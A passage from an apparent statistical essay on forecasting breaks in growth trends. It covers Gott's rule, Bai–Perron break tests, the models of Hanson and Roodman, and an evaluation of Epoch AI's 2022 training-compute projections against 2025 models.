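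The formula fails if the record has no breaks. It then gives a 100% chance that none will occur, because the scale-free prior puts so much weight on rates near zero. Sevilla and Erdil solve this by adding one imaginary break. For consistency, they recommend adding it to records with breaks too, which raises the exponent from k to k + 1. A uniform prior, with equal weight on every rate, gives the same result. With this change, two breaks in 70 years imply a 33% chance of another within ten years.

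Adding an imaginary break can easily make breaks look too likely. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes a similar criticism of the original rule, which gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance in the first trial. The paper suggests setting the initial chance from similar cases or common sense. For a trend, that could mean looking at how often related series have changed pace.

### Where the record starts

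If both breaks happened in the last 15 years of a 70-year record, a forecaster who uses only those 15 years still counts two breaks, but puts the chance of another within ten years at 1 − (15/25)², or 64%.

The table shows the effect of the starting point on a ten-year forecast. The last two columns use the scale-free prior.

| Record with two breaks | Chance of a break, scale-free prior | Chance of a break, uniform prior | Chance of two or more breaks | Average time before the next break, within the decade |
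|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years | 23% | 33% | 4% | 8.8 years |
| 30 years | 44% | 58% | 16% | 7.5 years |
| 15 years | 64% | 78% | 35% | 6.0 years |

The starting point matters considerably more than the choice between these two priors. Suppose an interval has 90% coverage as long as the present era lasts. If the chance of a break is 23%, overall coverage is at least 69%, even if every break pushes the outcome outside the interval. If the chance is 64%, the minimum is 32%. Actual coverage would be higher, since the outcome may stay inside the interval after a small break or one in the ninth year.

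If breaks arrive at a constant rate, the longer record is better, because its 55 years without a break are evidence that breaks are rare. But at a constant rate, two breaks in 70 years would both fall in the last 15 years only about 5% of the time. Breaks may have become more frequent, or the early data may be too sparse to show them. Either would be a reason to use the shorter record, but the early years shouldn't be dropped simply because they contain no breaks.

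A record that starts at a break needs another adjustment. Sevilla and Erdil point out that the opening event gives no information about the rate, since the forecaster chose the starting date to include it. In their example, Chile had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in 2010, 2014 and 2015. Starting in 2010 and counting only the two later ones, they put the chance of another between mid-2022 and 2030 at 62%. Starting in 1906, with 13 later earthquakes, they get 56%. The starting point matters less here because the recent rate was not far above the long-run one, but forecasters can't make that comparison for a trend with only two breaks.

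### Do trends that have lasted tend to last?

The break formula uses the number of breaks and the length of the record, but not the date of the latest break. For a 70-year record with two breaks, it gives a 23% chance of another within ten years whether the present era is 10 or 50 years old, although one might expect the older trend to be safer.

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last from its age alone. As Gott (2007) explains in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, if we observe something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of that life, in which case its remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. By the same reasoning, something a years old has a chance of a/(a + h) of lasting at least h more years. A 10-year-old trend therefore has a 50% chance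 of ending within ten years, and a 50-year-old trend has a 17% chance.

Gott's rule is the break formula with k = 1 and a record that covers only the present era, so a forecaster who uses it ignores all earlier eras.

Gott tested the 95% range on the 313 world leaders in power on the day the 1993 paper appeared. The range was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. This is close to the stated 95%, but the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one, so the range gives very little information about any particular leader.

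In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) argues that the rule does not justify forecasts for things whose age we know. Half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't mean a 12-year-old dog has a 50% chance of reaching 24. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old among colleagues' pets and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

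Gott replies that the rule applies to a randomly chosen dog, not to the oldest or youngest in a group. He also would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see it begin. Similarly, people often start forecasting a trend because it has just sped up, in which case the present is not a random moment in its lifetime.

Caves accepts the rule if we cannot identify a typical lifetime for the thing being predicted. Formally, the prior probability of a total lifetime L must be proportional to 1/L². This condition is hard to meet for an economic or technological trend, since we usually know something about how long investment booms or generations of a technology last.

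The Lindy effect is the more general tendency for things that have lasted longer to have longer left. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that things need not grow sturdier with age for this to happen, though that is a common explanation. Even if the chance of ending is the same every year, each year of survival is evidence that this chance is low, so our estimate of the remaining lifetime rises.

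The constant-rate view and the Lindy effect are compatible, because under both the estimated chance of a break falls as a trend lasts longer. In the break formula, ten more years without a break lengthen the record from 70 years to 80 and lower the chance of a break in the following decade from 23% to 21%. By Gott's rule, that chance falls from 50% to 33% as a trend goes from 10 to 20 years old. The disagreement is about whether all eras share one break rate. The earlier eras are useful evidence if they do, but the age of the present era is more informative if each era has its own rate. Three eras are too few to settle this.

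Ord also shows that the Lindy effect, in which older trends have longer left, persists if the yearly chance of a break rises in proportion to a trend's age but we don't know how steeply. In that case, a 10-year-old trend has only about a 25% chance of lasting another ten years, instead of 50%. The effect disappears if the yearly chance rises exponentially, as it does in human old age. It also fades in the long run if we know that the chance cannot be below some minimum.

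### When an input runs out

Some trends have to end because they use up something limited, so their age is a poor guide to how much longer they will last. In one of Gott's own examples, Bill Clinton had been US president for 127 days in May 1993, and Gott's rule gave an upper limit of 4,953 more days in office. A calculation that included the two-term limit and the records of past presidents gave 2,796, and Clinton served 2,795 more.

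Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extend the trend in AI capabilities three years ahead but warn that it could slow if training compute grows more slowly.

Suppose the imaginary series grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and 0.4 of that comes from an input that can grow only another thousandfold, or 3 orders of magnitude. The input reaches its limit after 3/0.4 = 7.5 years, and the series then grows by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year unless something replaces the input. The expected ten-year rise is 5 orders of magnitude instead of 6. A constant break rate would be badly wrong here, because the break is unlikely in the first few years and almost certain by the eighth.

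A rough estimate of the limit is enough, because even ten times as much of the input would delay reaching it by only 2.5 years. In practice, growth may slow sooner as the input becomes more expensive, or continue past that point because people find a substitute.

### Finding breaks in the record

The number of past breaks, k, is itself an estimate. The standard method, developed by the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, takes a given number of breaks and finds the dates that minimise the sum of squared departures from each segment's own average or trend. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) describes an algorithm that avoids trying every combination of dates by building the best division of a long period from the best divisions of shorter ones. The analyst can then test one break against none, two against one, and so on, until another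 break no longer improves the fit significantly.

More breaks always fit at least as well, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Instead of a test, many use the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n

Here n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of squared departures and p is the number of parameters. The analyst chooses the number of breaks with the lowest BIC. Each added break reduces the first term by improving the fit and increases the second by adding parameters.

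Neither approach works if segments can be very short. A segment with one observation fits its own average perfectly, so enough such segments reduce RSS to zero, and BIC falls without limit. The analyst therefore sets a minimum length, often 15% of the record. For the 12 yearly changes in the imaginary series, that is about two changes, which is hardly enough to measure an average, let alone the scatter around it. A minimum of four is safer, but it allows at most two breaks and prevents the analyst from finding an era that began in the last three years.

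When an exponential trend changes pace, its level usually doesn't jump, so the old and new trend lines meet on a logarithmic scale. Estima, a statistical software company, warns that the Bai–Perron method cannot handle this case when applied to levels. Applying the method to yearly changes avoids the problem, because a change of slope in the levels is a shift in the average yearly change.

### Choosing the date after seeing the data

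Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, distinguishes tests for a break at a known date from tests that search for the date. If the analyst chooses the date in advance, based on theory or history, the usual statistic for a change in one average must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. If the analyst searches the middle 70% of a long record for the date with the largest statistic, the threshold should be about 8.7. An analyst who searches but keeps the 3.84 threshold will find a break in roughly a third of the records that have none.

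An analyst who looks at a graph and tests only the date that stands out has also searched many dates. The search also exaggerates the size of the change, because it favours dates at which chance has widened the gap between the averages before and after. Autocorrelation makes both problems worse, since a run of good years can look like a new era.

The higher threshold makes real breaks hard to confirm. Suppose growth in the imaginary series halves to 0.3 after the first 12 years. If we know the date of the change, we need about six more years of data for an even chance of detecting it. If we have to search for the date, we need about 30. The new era could easily end before we detect it.

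### How soon could we detect an acceleration in AI?

New AI models appear far more often than once a year, so a change in the trend might be detected sooner. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability scale. They then used simulated data to test how quickly a sudden acceleration would show up on such a scale.

Ho and colleagues typically simulated about 60 new models a year, with capabilities rising along a straight line until progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast. Each model had scores on only some of the benchmarks. They estimated capabilities from these scores, then fitted two joined lines to the leading models and estimated the date of the break from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected when the second slope exceeded the first by a chosen factor.

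With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in speed within two to three months if all models accelerated. Larger accelerations were hardly any quicker to detect. Noise mattered much more. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

But the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in speed, a reported acceleration raises that chance only to about 23% at the 38% rate, even if the method detects every real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation, not as proof.

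Changes in the trend may be even harder to detect reliably in real data than in the simulations, where each model's departure from the trend is independent of the others. If shocks to capabilities persist, as in a random walk, a run of them can change the slope of the line without any change in the underlying growth rate, so false alarms would probably be more common. Epoch AI also notes that real accelerations may be gradual, whereas the test assumes a single sudden break.

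### How many eras are there?

The number of eras is partly the analyst's choice. Ho and colleagues applied their method to real benchmark scores and found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of their threshold of 2 for counting a break. A threshold of 1.9 would have added a break to the record.

The choice also affects the interval. Suppose the first eight yearly changes in the imaginary series average 0.5 and the last four average 0.8, so the overall average is still 0.6. Allowing a break after the eighth year reduces the sum of squared departures by 24%. Analysts use two versions of BIC to decide whether to include the break. One counts only the new average as an extra parameter and requires a reduction of at least 19%, so the break is included. The other also counts the date of the break and requires at least 34%, so the break is left out.

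An analyst who sees one era forecasts a ten-year rise of 6 orders of magnitude, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 8.3. One who sees two eras extends the recent rate of 0.8 orders of magnitude a year and forecasts a rise of 8, which is a hundred times as much. The second analyst's interval is 5.1 to 10.9, based on only four years in the present era and scatter estimated from both eras. The two also disagree about the chance of another break within ten years. Using Sevilla and Erdil's extra break, the first analyst puts it at 45% and the second at 70%.

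Averaging the two forecasts is better than picking one, but the weights also depend on whether we count the date as a parameter. If we derive them from BIC, the two-era forecast gets about 31% of the weight when we count it and about 60% when we don't.

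## How fast might growth be in the next era?

If the present trend ends before the target date, the forecast also needs a growth rate for the era that follows. The simplest approach is to treat the growth rates of the past eras and the next one as draws from the same fixed distribution. This assumes the eras are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing their growth rates, we would consider every ordering of those rates equally likely.

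### The interval for one new draw

Suppose the record has k eras. We take the logarithm of each era's growth rate and calculate the mean and standard deviation, s, of those logarithms. If they follow a normal distribution, the interval for the next era is

mean ± t(k−1) × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t(k−1) is the multiplier from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new era's departure from the true mean, and 1/k allows for the error in the estimated mean. This is the random-walk formula with eras instead of years, for a record of k eras and a forecast horizon of one.

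Logarithms suit growth rates that differ by large factors. They also give the same interval whether we work with growth rates or doubling times.

Published estimates of the doubling time of AI training compute are 20, 6 and 10 months for three eras. Their natural logarithms are 3.00, 1.79 and 2.30, with a mean of 2.36 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The mean corresponds to a doubling time of 10.6 months. Multiplying 0.60 by √(4/3) gives 0.70.

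For a 50% interval, the multiplier with two degrees of freedom is 0.82, so the limits are 0.57 on either side of the mean. That is a factor of 1.8 on the original scale, which gives an interval of about 6 to 19 months. For a 90% interval, the multiplier is 2.92, the factor is 7.7, and the interval is about 1.4 to 81 months. Over ten years, growth would add between 1.9 and 6 orders of magnitude within the 50% interval, and between 0.4 and 26 within the 90% interval.

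### Why the tails are so wide

The table shows how far the interval's limits would be from the central estimate for different numbers of eras, if the standard deviation were still 0.60. A factor of 2 means the interval runs from half the central doubling time to twice it.

| Past eras | Factor for a 50% interval | Factor for a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 107 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
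| 5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Having fewer eras makes the 90% interval much wider but hardly changes the 50% interval. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the standard deviation. With three eras, a 90% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.35 to 2.7, so a typical era could differ from the average by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 14.

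With two eras, the standard deviation is estimated from a single difference, which could be small by chance. Suppose the imaginary series has had two eras, growing by 0.5 and 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. The 50% interval for growth in the next era is a reasonable 0.42 to 0.95, but the 90% interval is 0.05 to 8.3. At the upper limit, the quantity would double every 13 days.

We can get almost the same middle range from the three doubling times without assuming a normal distribution. If the four eras are exchangeable, the fourth is equally likely to be the fastest, the second fastest, the third or the slowest. The next doubling time therefore has a 25% chance of being under 6 months, a 25% chance of being over 20 months, and a 50% chance of being in between. But we can't tell from this argument how far outside the old range a new era might fall. With k past eras, the chance that the next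 one falls within their range is (k − 1)/(k + 1), so it takes 19 eras for that range to serve as a 90% interval.

The tails therefore depend almost entirely on the assumed distribution. A second forecaster could accept the same three eras but treat 0.60 as the true standard deviation and use a normal distribution. The chance of a doubling time under 6 months would then be 21% instead of 25%, which is close enough for most purposes. But the chance of a doubling time under one month would be 0.035% instead of 3.9%, about a hundredfold lower. Three eras are too few to show which distribution is right. The 99% interval from Student's t distribution runs from eight hours to 900 years, a sign that the formula doesn't account for what is physically or economically possible.

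Taking logarithms also assumes that growth will not stop or reverse in the next era. If we apply the formula directly to the three growth rates, the 90% interval runs from a fall of 0.33 orders of magnitude a year to a rise of 1.09. This gives a 13% chance of no growth or a decline, and the shortest doubling time in the interval becomes 3.3 months instead of 1.4.

### Regimes drawn from a common distribution

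Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) developed this idea into a full forecasting method in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, which appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2006. Each regime has its own average level, persistence and size of shocks, drawn from a distribution common to all regimes. The method estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from the regimes in the record. The more similar past regimes are, the more information they provide about the next one.

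The method also estimates the chance of a break from the lengths of past regimes. It then simulates many futures. In some, the present regime lasts until the target date. In others, one or more breaks occur, and the simulation draws new parameters from the common distribution after each one. The final forecast weights these futures by their probabilities, so new regimes count for more in longer-range forecasts. The method can also average over different numbers of past breaks if the analyst is unsure how many there were.

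Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on monthly interest rates for three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks in the data from 1947 to 1997, giving seven regimes that lasted between 3 and 13 years on average. The regimes differed most in volatility. Shocks in the most volatile regime had over 150 times the variance of shocks in the least volatile.

They then forecast the next 60 months, during which rates fell sharply. Allowing for new breaks reduced the share of outcomes outside the 90% intervals from 35% to 18% overall, and from 67% to 0% in 2001 and 2002. It also reduced the typical error of the central forecast from 1.58 to 1.37 percentage points. Methods that used the whole record or only the latest five years had errors of about 2 points.

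The test is less convincing than these figures look. All 60 forecasts start from December 1997, so they are closer to one test than to 60, and rates happened to fall a lot during the period. The percentages also imply that the intervals that allowed for breaks missed about 11 of 36 outcomes before 2001, while those that assumed no breaks missed about 5.

Pesaran and colleagues found that most of their prior assumptions made little difference to the results, except the one about how much regimes can differ. When they set this amount too low, the estimated regimes clustered around a common average. If data from seven regimes can't correct a poor choice of this assumption, data from three are even less likely to.

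### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to all of human economic history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He used 54 estimates of world product (the total value of goods and services) going back two million years. In the version revised in May 2000, his preferred model has three modes of exponential growth. Each faster mode takes over from the one before, suddenly or gradually, as it becomes large enough. For comparison, Hanson added an earlier mode, the growth in the size of the largest animal brains.

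| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140-fold |

Hanson assumed that the speed-up at each transition is a draw from the same distribution. Dividing the industrial doubling time by each past speed-up gives the next era a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

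The formula for a new draw gives a 90% interval of 0.8 to 4.5 weeks for these three speed-ups. The interval is narrow because the speed-ups happen to be similar. But one of them compares hunting with brain growth, and Hanson acknowledges that brain size is not obviously a measure of world product. With only the other two speed-ups, the interval runs from about a day to 25 weeks.

The choice of model matters even more, because two models that fit two million years of data about equally well imply very different uncertainty about the next era. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which has an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the preferred model. It needs an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, to describe the slow start of industrial growth. Its speed-ups range from less than fourfold to nearly 300-fold. By Hanson's method, the next doubling time could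 be anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years, and the 90% interval for a new draw runs from less than a day to 75 years.

Hanson's summaries varied too. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from June 1998, gives a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time. In a later abstract, Hanson writes only that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode, and gives its expected doubling time as days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that within a century or so the economy will move in less than five years to a mode in which it doubles every month or faster.

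The date of the next transition is harder to estimate. If the industrial mode multiplied world product by as much as hunting or farming did, the preferred model has it ending in 1976 or 1996, before it became dominant. Using the brain mode's growth factor instead gives 2072. When Hanson counted only the growth of each mode's own part of the economy while that mode was dominant, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120.

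To test the models, Hanson fitted them to data up to 1900 and forecast growth over the next century. The sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise in world product and the preferred model predicted a 22-fold rise, while the actual rise was 37-fold. This is a fair test of whether the models can describe a mode that has already begun, but not of whether they can predict the speed of the next one.

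Growth since then has been slower than the preferred model implies. In that model, the economy is halfway between the farming and industrial growth rates by 2020, and output doubles in about 13 years during the preceding two decades. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates that output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. The economy has never reached the 6.3-year doubling time on which Hanson's forecast of a few weeks depends.

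The early data are also doubtful. Hanson's series has a population of half a million in 750,000 BC, based on an estimate from 1984. Roodman multiplied the land area and population density given for that estimate and got 9.65 million. That is more than double the 4 million usually assumed for 10,000 BC, so if it is right, population could not have grown steadily throughout the hunting era. Probably nobody knows the early population well enough to tell whether it did.

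### One accelerating process

Another way to describe the same history is as one process whose growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits such a model to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. A larger economy has more people and resources to produce new ideas, and those ideas make it grow faster still. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, the model is

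growth rate = c × (world product)^B

where c is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46% and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. A doubling that took 19 years would be followed by doublings of 13 years, 9 years, 6 years and so on. These times add up to about 60 years even if there are infinitely many of them, so output reaches infinity at a finite date.

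In Roodman's fitted model, random shocks make it uncertain when output becomes infinite, but they hardly affect whether it does. The median date is 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median is 16 years either side. Roodman doesn't expect actual output to become infinite. The model leaves out limits such as natural resources, and in one simulation that includes them, growth speeds up and then output collapses. Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

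In this model, eras are only stretches of unusually good or bad luck around a single accelerating trend. The forecast therefore doesn't require drawing a next era from a distribution of past ones, and the small number of past eras no longer limits it. The narrow range around 2047 depends on this assumption and covers only errors in the fitted parameters. Roodman also simulated future paths that include random shocks, but notes that even these leave out the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. The median date changes to 2060 if the model is fitted to data that go back a million years and are yearly after 1950, and to 2175 if it is fitted to population instead of output.

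Roodman also checked whether the model could have predicted each observation from earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts from data up to 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while the four values since 1990 were low. If the shocks were independent, the chance of any particular three observations in a row all being above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand. Industrial growth therefore looks more like a new era than the model allows.

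The evidence from before the industrial era is too poor to settle the question. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traces a widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Using population data up to 1700, Garfinkel estimates B is between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes steady exponential growth. A single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration.

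In a reply, the researcher Paul Christiano points out that a model with three separate exponentials fits growth after 1500 poorly, even though its extra parameters should make it fit better. Garfinkel answers that the transition to industry need not look like one exponential overtaking another, and that population figures for much of the world are guesswork until fairly recently. Christiano's forecast depends little on which model is right. Since growth has often accelerated in the past, Christiano gives a significant chance of acceleration during each doubling of output, though a lower chance now because growth has been slowing for decades.

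### Are past eras a fair guide to the next one?

Hanson's forecast depends on which feature of the eras we treat as exchangeable. He used the speed-ups from one era to the next. If we use the doubling times themselves, the three eras of world product give a central estimate of about 1,100 years for the next era's doubling time, with a 50% interval from 8 to 150,000 years. Growth would then probably be much slower than in the industrial era. Almost nobody would make that forecast, but it uses the same formula and history as the forecast of a few weeks.

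The choice still matters, but less, for the three doubling times of 20, 6 and 10 months. Between them are two changes of pace, a large acceleration and then a smaller slowdown. Treating those changes as exchangeable lowers the central estimate from 10.6 months to 7 and widens the 50% interval from 6–19 months to 1.6–31 months.

We can't tell from a short record which choice is right. If growth rates are exchangeable, three eras will occur in order of increasing speed one time in six, so the order of hunting, farming and industry is only weak evidence against exchangeability. Including brain growth lowers the chance to one in 24, which is stronger evidence if that mode belongs in the series. The sizes of the changes contain more information than their order, but to use them we have to assume a distribution, which we can't establish from three eras.

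Forecasters need evidence about what causes growth. Garfinkel thinks growth probably had different drivers in each period. Human evolution may have been the main driver for foragers. Farming societies grew by clearing land, improving crops and accumulating capital such as draft animals, and industrial societies added fossil fuels and organised research. The eras can still be exchangeable if their causes differ, because exchangeability requires only that we have no reason to expect the next era to be faster or slower than the others. But if we know that an important input is running out, or that a new technology has removed an old limit, we have such a reason and should move the centre of the forecast. Three past rates give little help in deciding how far to move it.

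Leaving out an era that seems unrepresentative can widen the range of growth rates we can't rule out. Suppose we decide that the era with a 20-month doubling time came from a different process. The remaining two, at 6 and 10 months, are more alike, so the 50% interval narrows to 5–12 months. However, the 90% interval widens to 0.5–126 months, because we now have only two eras to judge the variation between eras from.

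Data from related technologies can narrow the interval. If five similar technologies have three eras each, and growth rates vary between eras by about the same proportion in all of them, we can estimate one shared standard deviation with ten degrees of freedom instead of two. If that estimate were again 0.60, the 90% interval for the next doubling time would be 3 to 38 months instead of 1.4 to 81. The technologies can have different average growth rates, but their eras need to be reasonably independent. They would not be if one event, such as a new kind of computer chip, started a new era in all five.

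## How have forecasts of AI training compute fared?

The doubling times of 20, 6 and 10 months in the three-era example are for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in an AI model's final training run. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated them from 123 notable systems dating from 1952 to 2022. In the same year, Epoch AI used these data to project training compute as far as 2080, explicitly allowing for the possibility that the current trend would end. Its first projected date was 2025, so we can start to score the projection.

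### How the eras were drawn

In the influential early study *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated from 15 systems that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov put the doubling time from 2018 to 2020 at more than two years.

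Neither rate would have made a good forecast. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. Extending the 3.4-month doubling trend from AlphaGo Zero to that date overestimates this figure by a factor of about 25,000, while doubling every two years from GPT-3 underestimates it by a factor of about 300.

Sevilla and colleagues had more systems and a much longer record, which they divided into three trends.

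| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Late 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

They got the intervals by resampling the systems 1,000 times and fitting a new line each time. They also multiplied each compute figure by a random factor between a half and two, because most of the figures are estimates. This treats each system's departure from the line as independent of the others. If departures persist from one system to the next, the intervals are too narrow, for the same reason that a line fitted to a random walk looks more precise than it is.

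The break around 2010 is clear in the data, but its exact date is hard to determine. Starting the second trend in 2012 instead barely changes either growth rate.

### Two eras or three?

The large-scale group is more doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues first picked its members by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. A lower threshold enlarges the group from 20 systems to 32 and lengthens its doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The growth rate therefore doesn't depend much on the threshold, but every threshold assumes that there are two groups to separate.

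Even if the large-scale trend counts as a third era, it did not replace the regular one. From late 2015, a few large companies began training models with 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute, while the compute used for other models kept doubling about every six months. Because this was a jump in level for only part of the field, it is questionable whether a forecaster should count it as a third draw from a distribution of growth rates.

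Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a single trend with a break at the end of 2017. Compute doubles every 3.7 months before the break and every 4.5 months after it, but every 5.7 months over the whole period. Growth is faster in both parts than overall because the fitted line drops about twentyfold at the break, which suggests that the mix of systems changed. Removing the large-scale models reduces the drop to fivefold. The paper's summary, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), calls the three eras one of its "more speculative contributions".

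Epoch AI later dropped the large-scale category. Its May 2024 update, which had three times as many compute estimates, defined frontier models as those among the ten largest when they came out. Between 2010 and 2024, compute grew 4.1-fold a year for notable models overall (doubling about every 5.9 months) and 5.3-fold a year for frontier models (doubling about every 5.0 months).

Whether there was another break depends on which models we look at. For notable models, the Bayesian information criterion favours one steady trend since 2010. For frontier models, it strongly favours a slowdown around 2018, to 4.2-fold a year. That figure excludes two game-playing programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Including them lowers it to 3.3-fold, which lengthens the recent doubling time from 5.8 months to 7.0. Both doubling times are shorter than the 10 months of the large-scale trend. A more recent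 summary by Epoch AI gives a single rate of 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

The record therefore supports two eras with some confidence, and a third only for certain groups of models. If a forecaster drops the third era and uses only the doubling times of 20 and 6 months, the 50% interval for the next era's doubling time widens from 6–19 months to 4–31 months.

### The 2022 projection

Epoch AI's projection used only two growth rates, the one before 2010 and the one after. It assumed that growth would eventually return to the slower rate, which roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Epoch AI simulated 10,000 future paths. For each one, the simulation

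- resampled the systems from 2010 onwards and re-estimated the fast growth rate
- did the same for the older systems, then averaged the result with the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time, on the grounds that Moore's law is better established than a few old systems would suggest
- drew a date at which growth would revert to the slow rate
- blended the two rates, giving the slow one more weight as time passed.

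The reversion date was based on how long spending on training could keep up with the trend. Compute that doubles every six months grows faster than its unit cost falls, so spending must grow much faster than the economy, which can't go on for long. Epoch AI considered three scenarios and weighted them using its best guesses. In the first, weighted 75%, the cost of computation takes 12 years to fall tenfold, and the fast trend can last about 8 more years. In the second, weighted 20%, the tenfold fall takes 7 years, specialised chips help somewhat, and the trend can last 12 years. In the third, weighted 5%, the fall takes 4 years, specialised chips help a lot, and the trend can last 18 years. Epoch AI also included a spread of dates around each scenario.

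The blended growth rate in year t is

growth rate = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1 − w)

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

where R is the reversion date. Epoch AI describes w as falling to one half at that date, but the formula gives 0.61. It reaches one half about 18% later, after 9.4 years in the 8-year scenario. On the reversion date itself, compute still doubles about every 9.6 months, which is closer to the fast rate than to the slow one.

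The method allows only one kind of break, in which growth falls back towards the old rate. It doesn't allow growth to speed up or to settle at a rate outside the range of the first two eras.

### Which input sets the width?

The table gives some of the projections for the largest model, as base-10 logarithms of the number of operations.

| Year | Central projection | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
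| 2025 | 25.90 | 25.33–26.14 | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 28.67 | 26.71–29.47 | 2.76 |
| 2040 | 32.42 | 29.27–34.71 | 5.44 |
| 2060 | 38.10 | 34.35–42.49 | 8.14 |

In 2025, the upper limit is 0.24 orders of magnitude above the centre. Error in the fast growth rate explains almost all of this. A doubling time of 5.0 months instead of 5.6 adds 0.23 over three years, and 5.0 months is the fast end of Sevilla and colleagues' 95% range for all models since 2010. The lower limit is 0.57 below the centre. The slow end of the same range explains only 0.19 of that, so the rest must come from paths that began reverting almost at once.

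The reversion date matters more in later years. With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, the formula gives total growth from 2022 to 2040 of 6.7 orders of magnitude if the reversion takes 8 years, 8.0 if it takes 12, and 9.2 if it takes 18. The first and last scenarios differ by 2.5 orders of magnitude, while varying the fast growth rate across its 95% range changes the 12-year total by only about 1.3. A judgment about when growth will slow therefore contributes more to the width of the forecast range than seventy years of data do.

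Each simulated path is a smooth curve with no future shocks, so the 2025 interval is closer to a confidence interval for the trend than to a prediction interval for the largest model. The largest model had already strayed far from the trend. Doubling every six months would have multiplied compute by about 32 in the two and a half years between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but the actual increase was 1.5-fold. A forecast made with the same method in 2017 would have been about 20 times too high by 2020.

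Epoch AI called its results "projections, not predictions", meaning that it had worked out what would happen if past trends continued. It doubted the projections partly because Moore's law might break down within a few decades, which would make them too high.

### The score for 2025

The first error was in the other direction, with the forecast too low. xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations (10^26.66), and Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 (10^26.70). Grok 4's compute was 3.6 times the interval's upper limit and more than six times the central projection.

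The comparison is a little unfair because the 2025 figures seem to refer to the start of the year. They match three years of growth from about 10^24, the size of the largest model in the 2022 data. But even if we move the upper limit forward along its path to 2030, both models clearly exceeded it, Grok-3 by a factor of 2.7 in February and Grok 4 by a factor of 1.7 in July.

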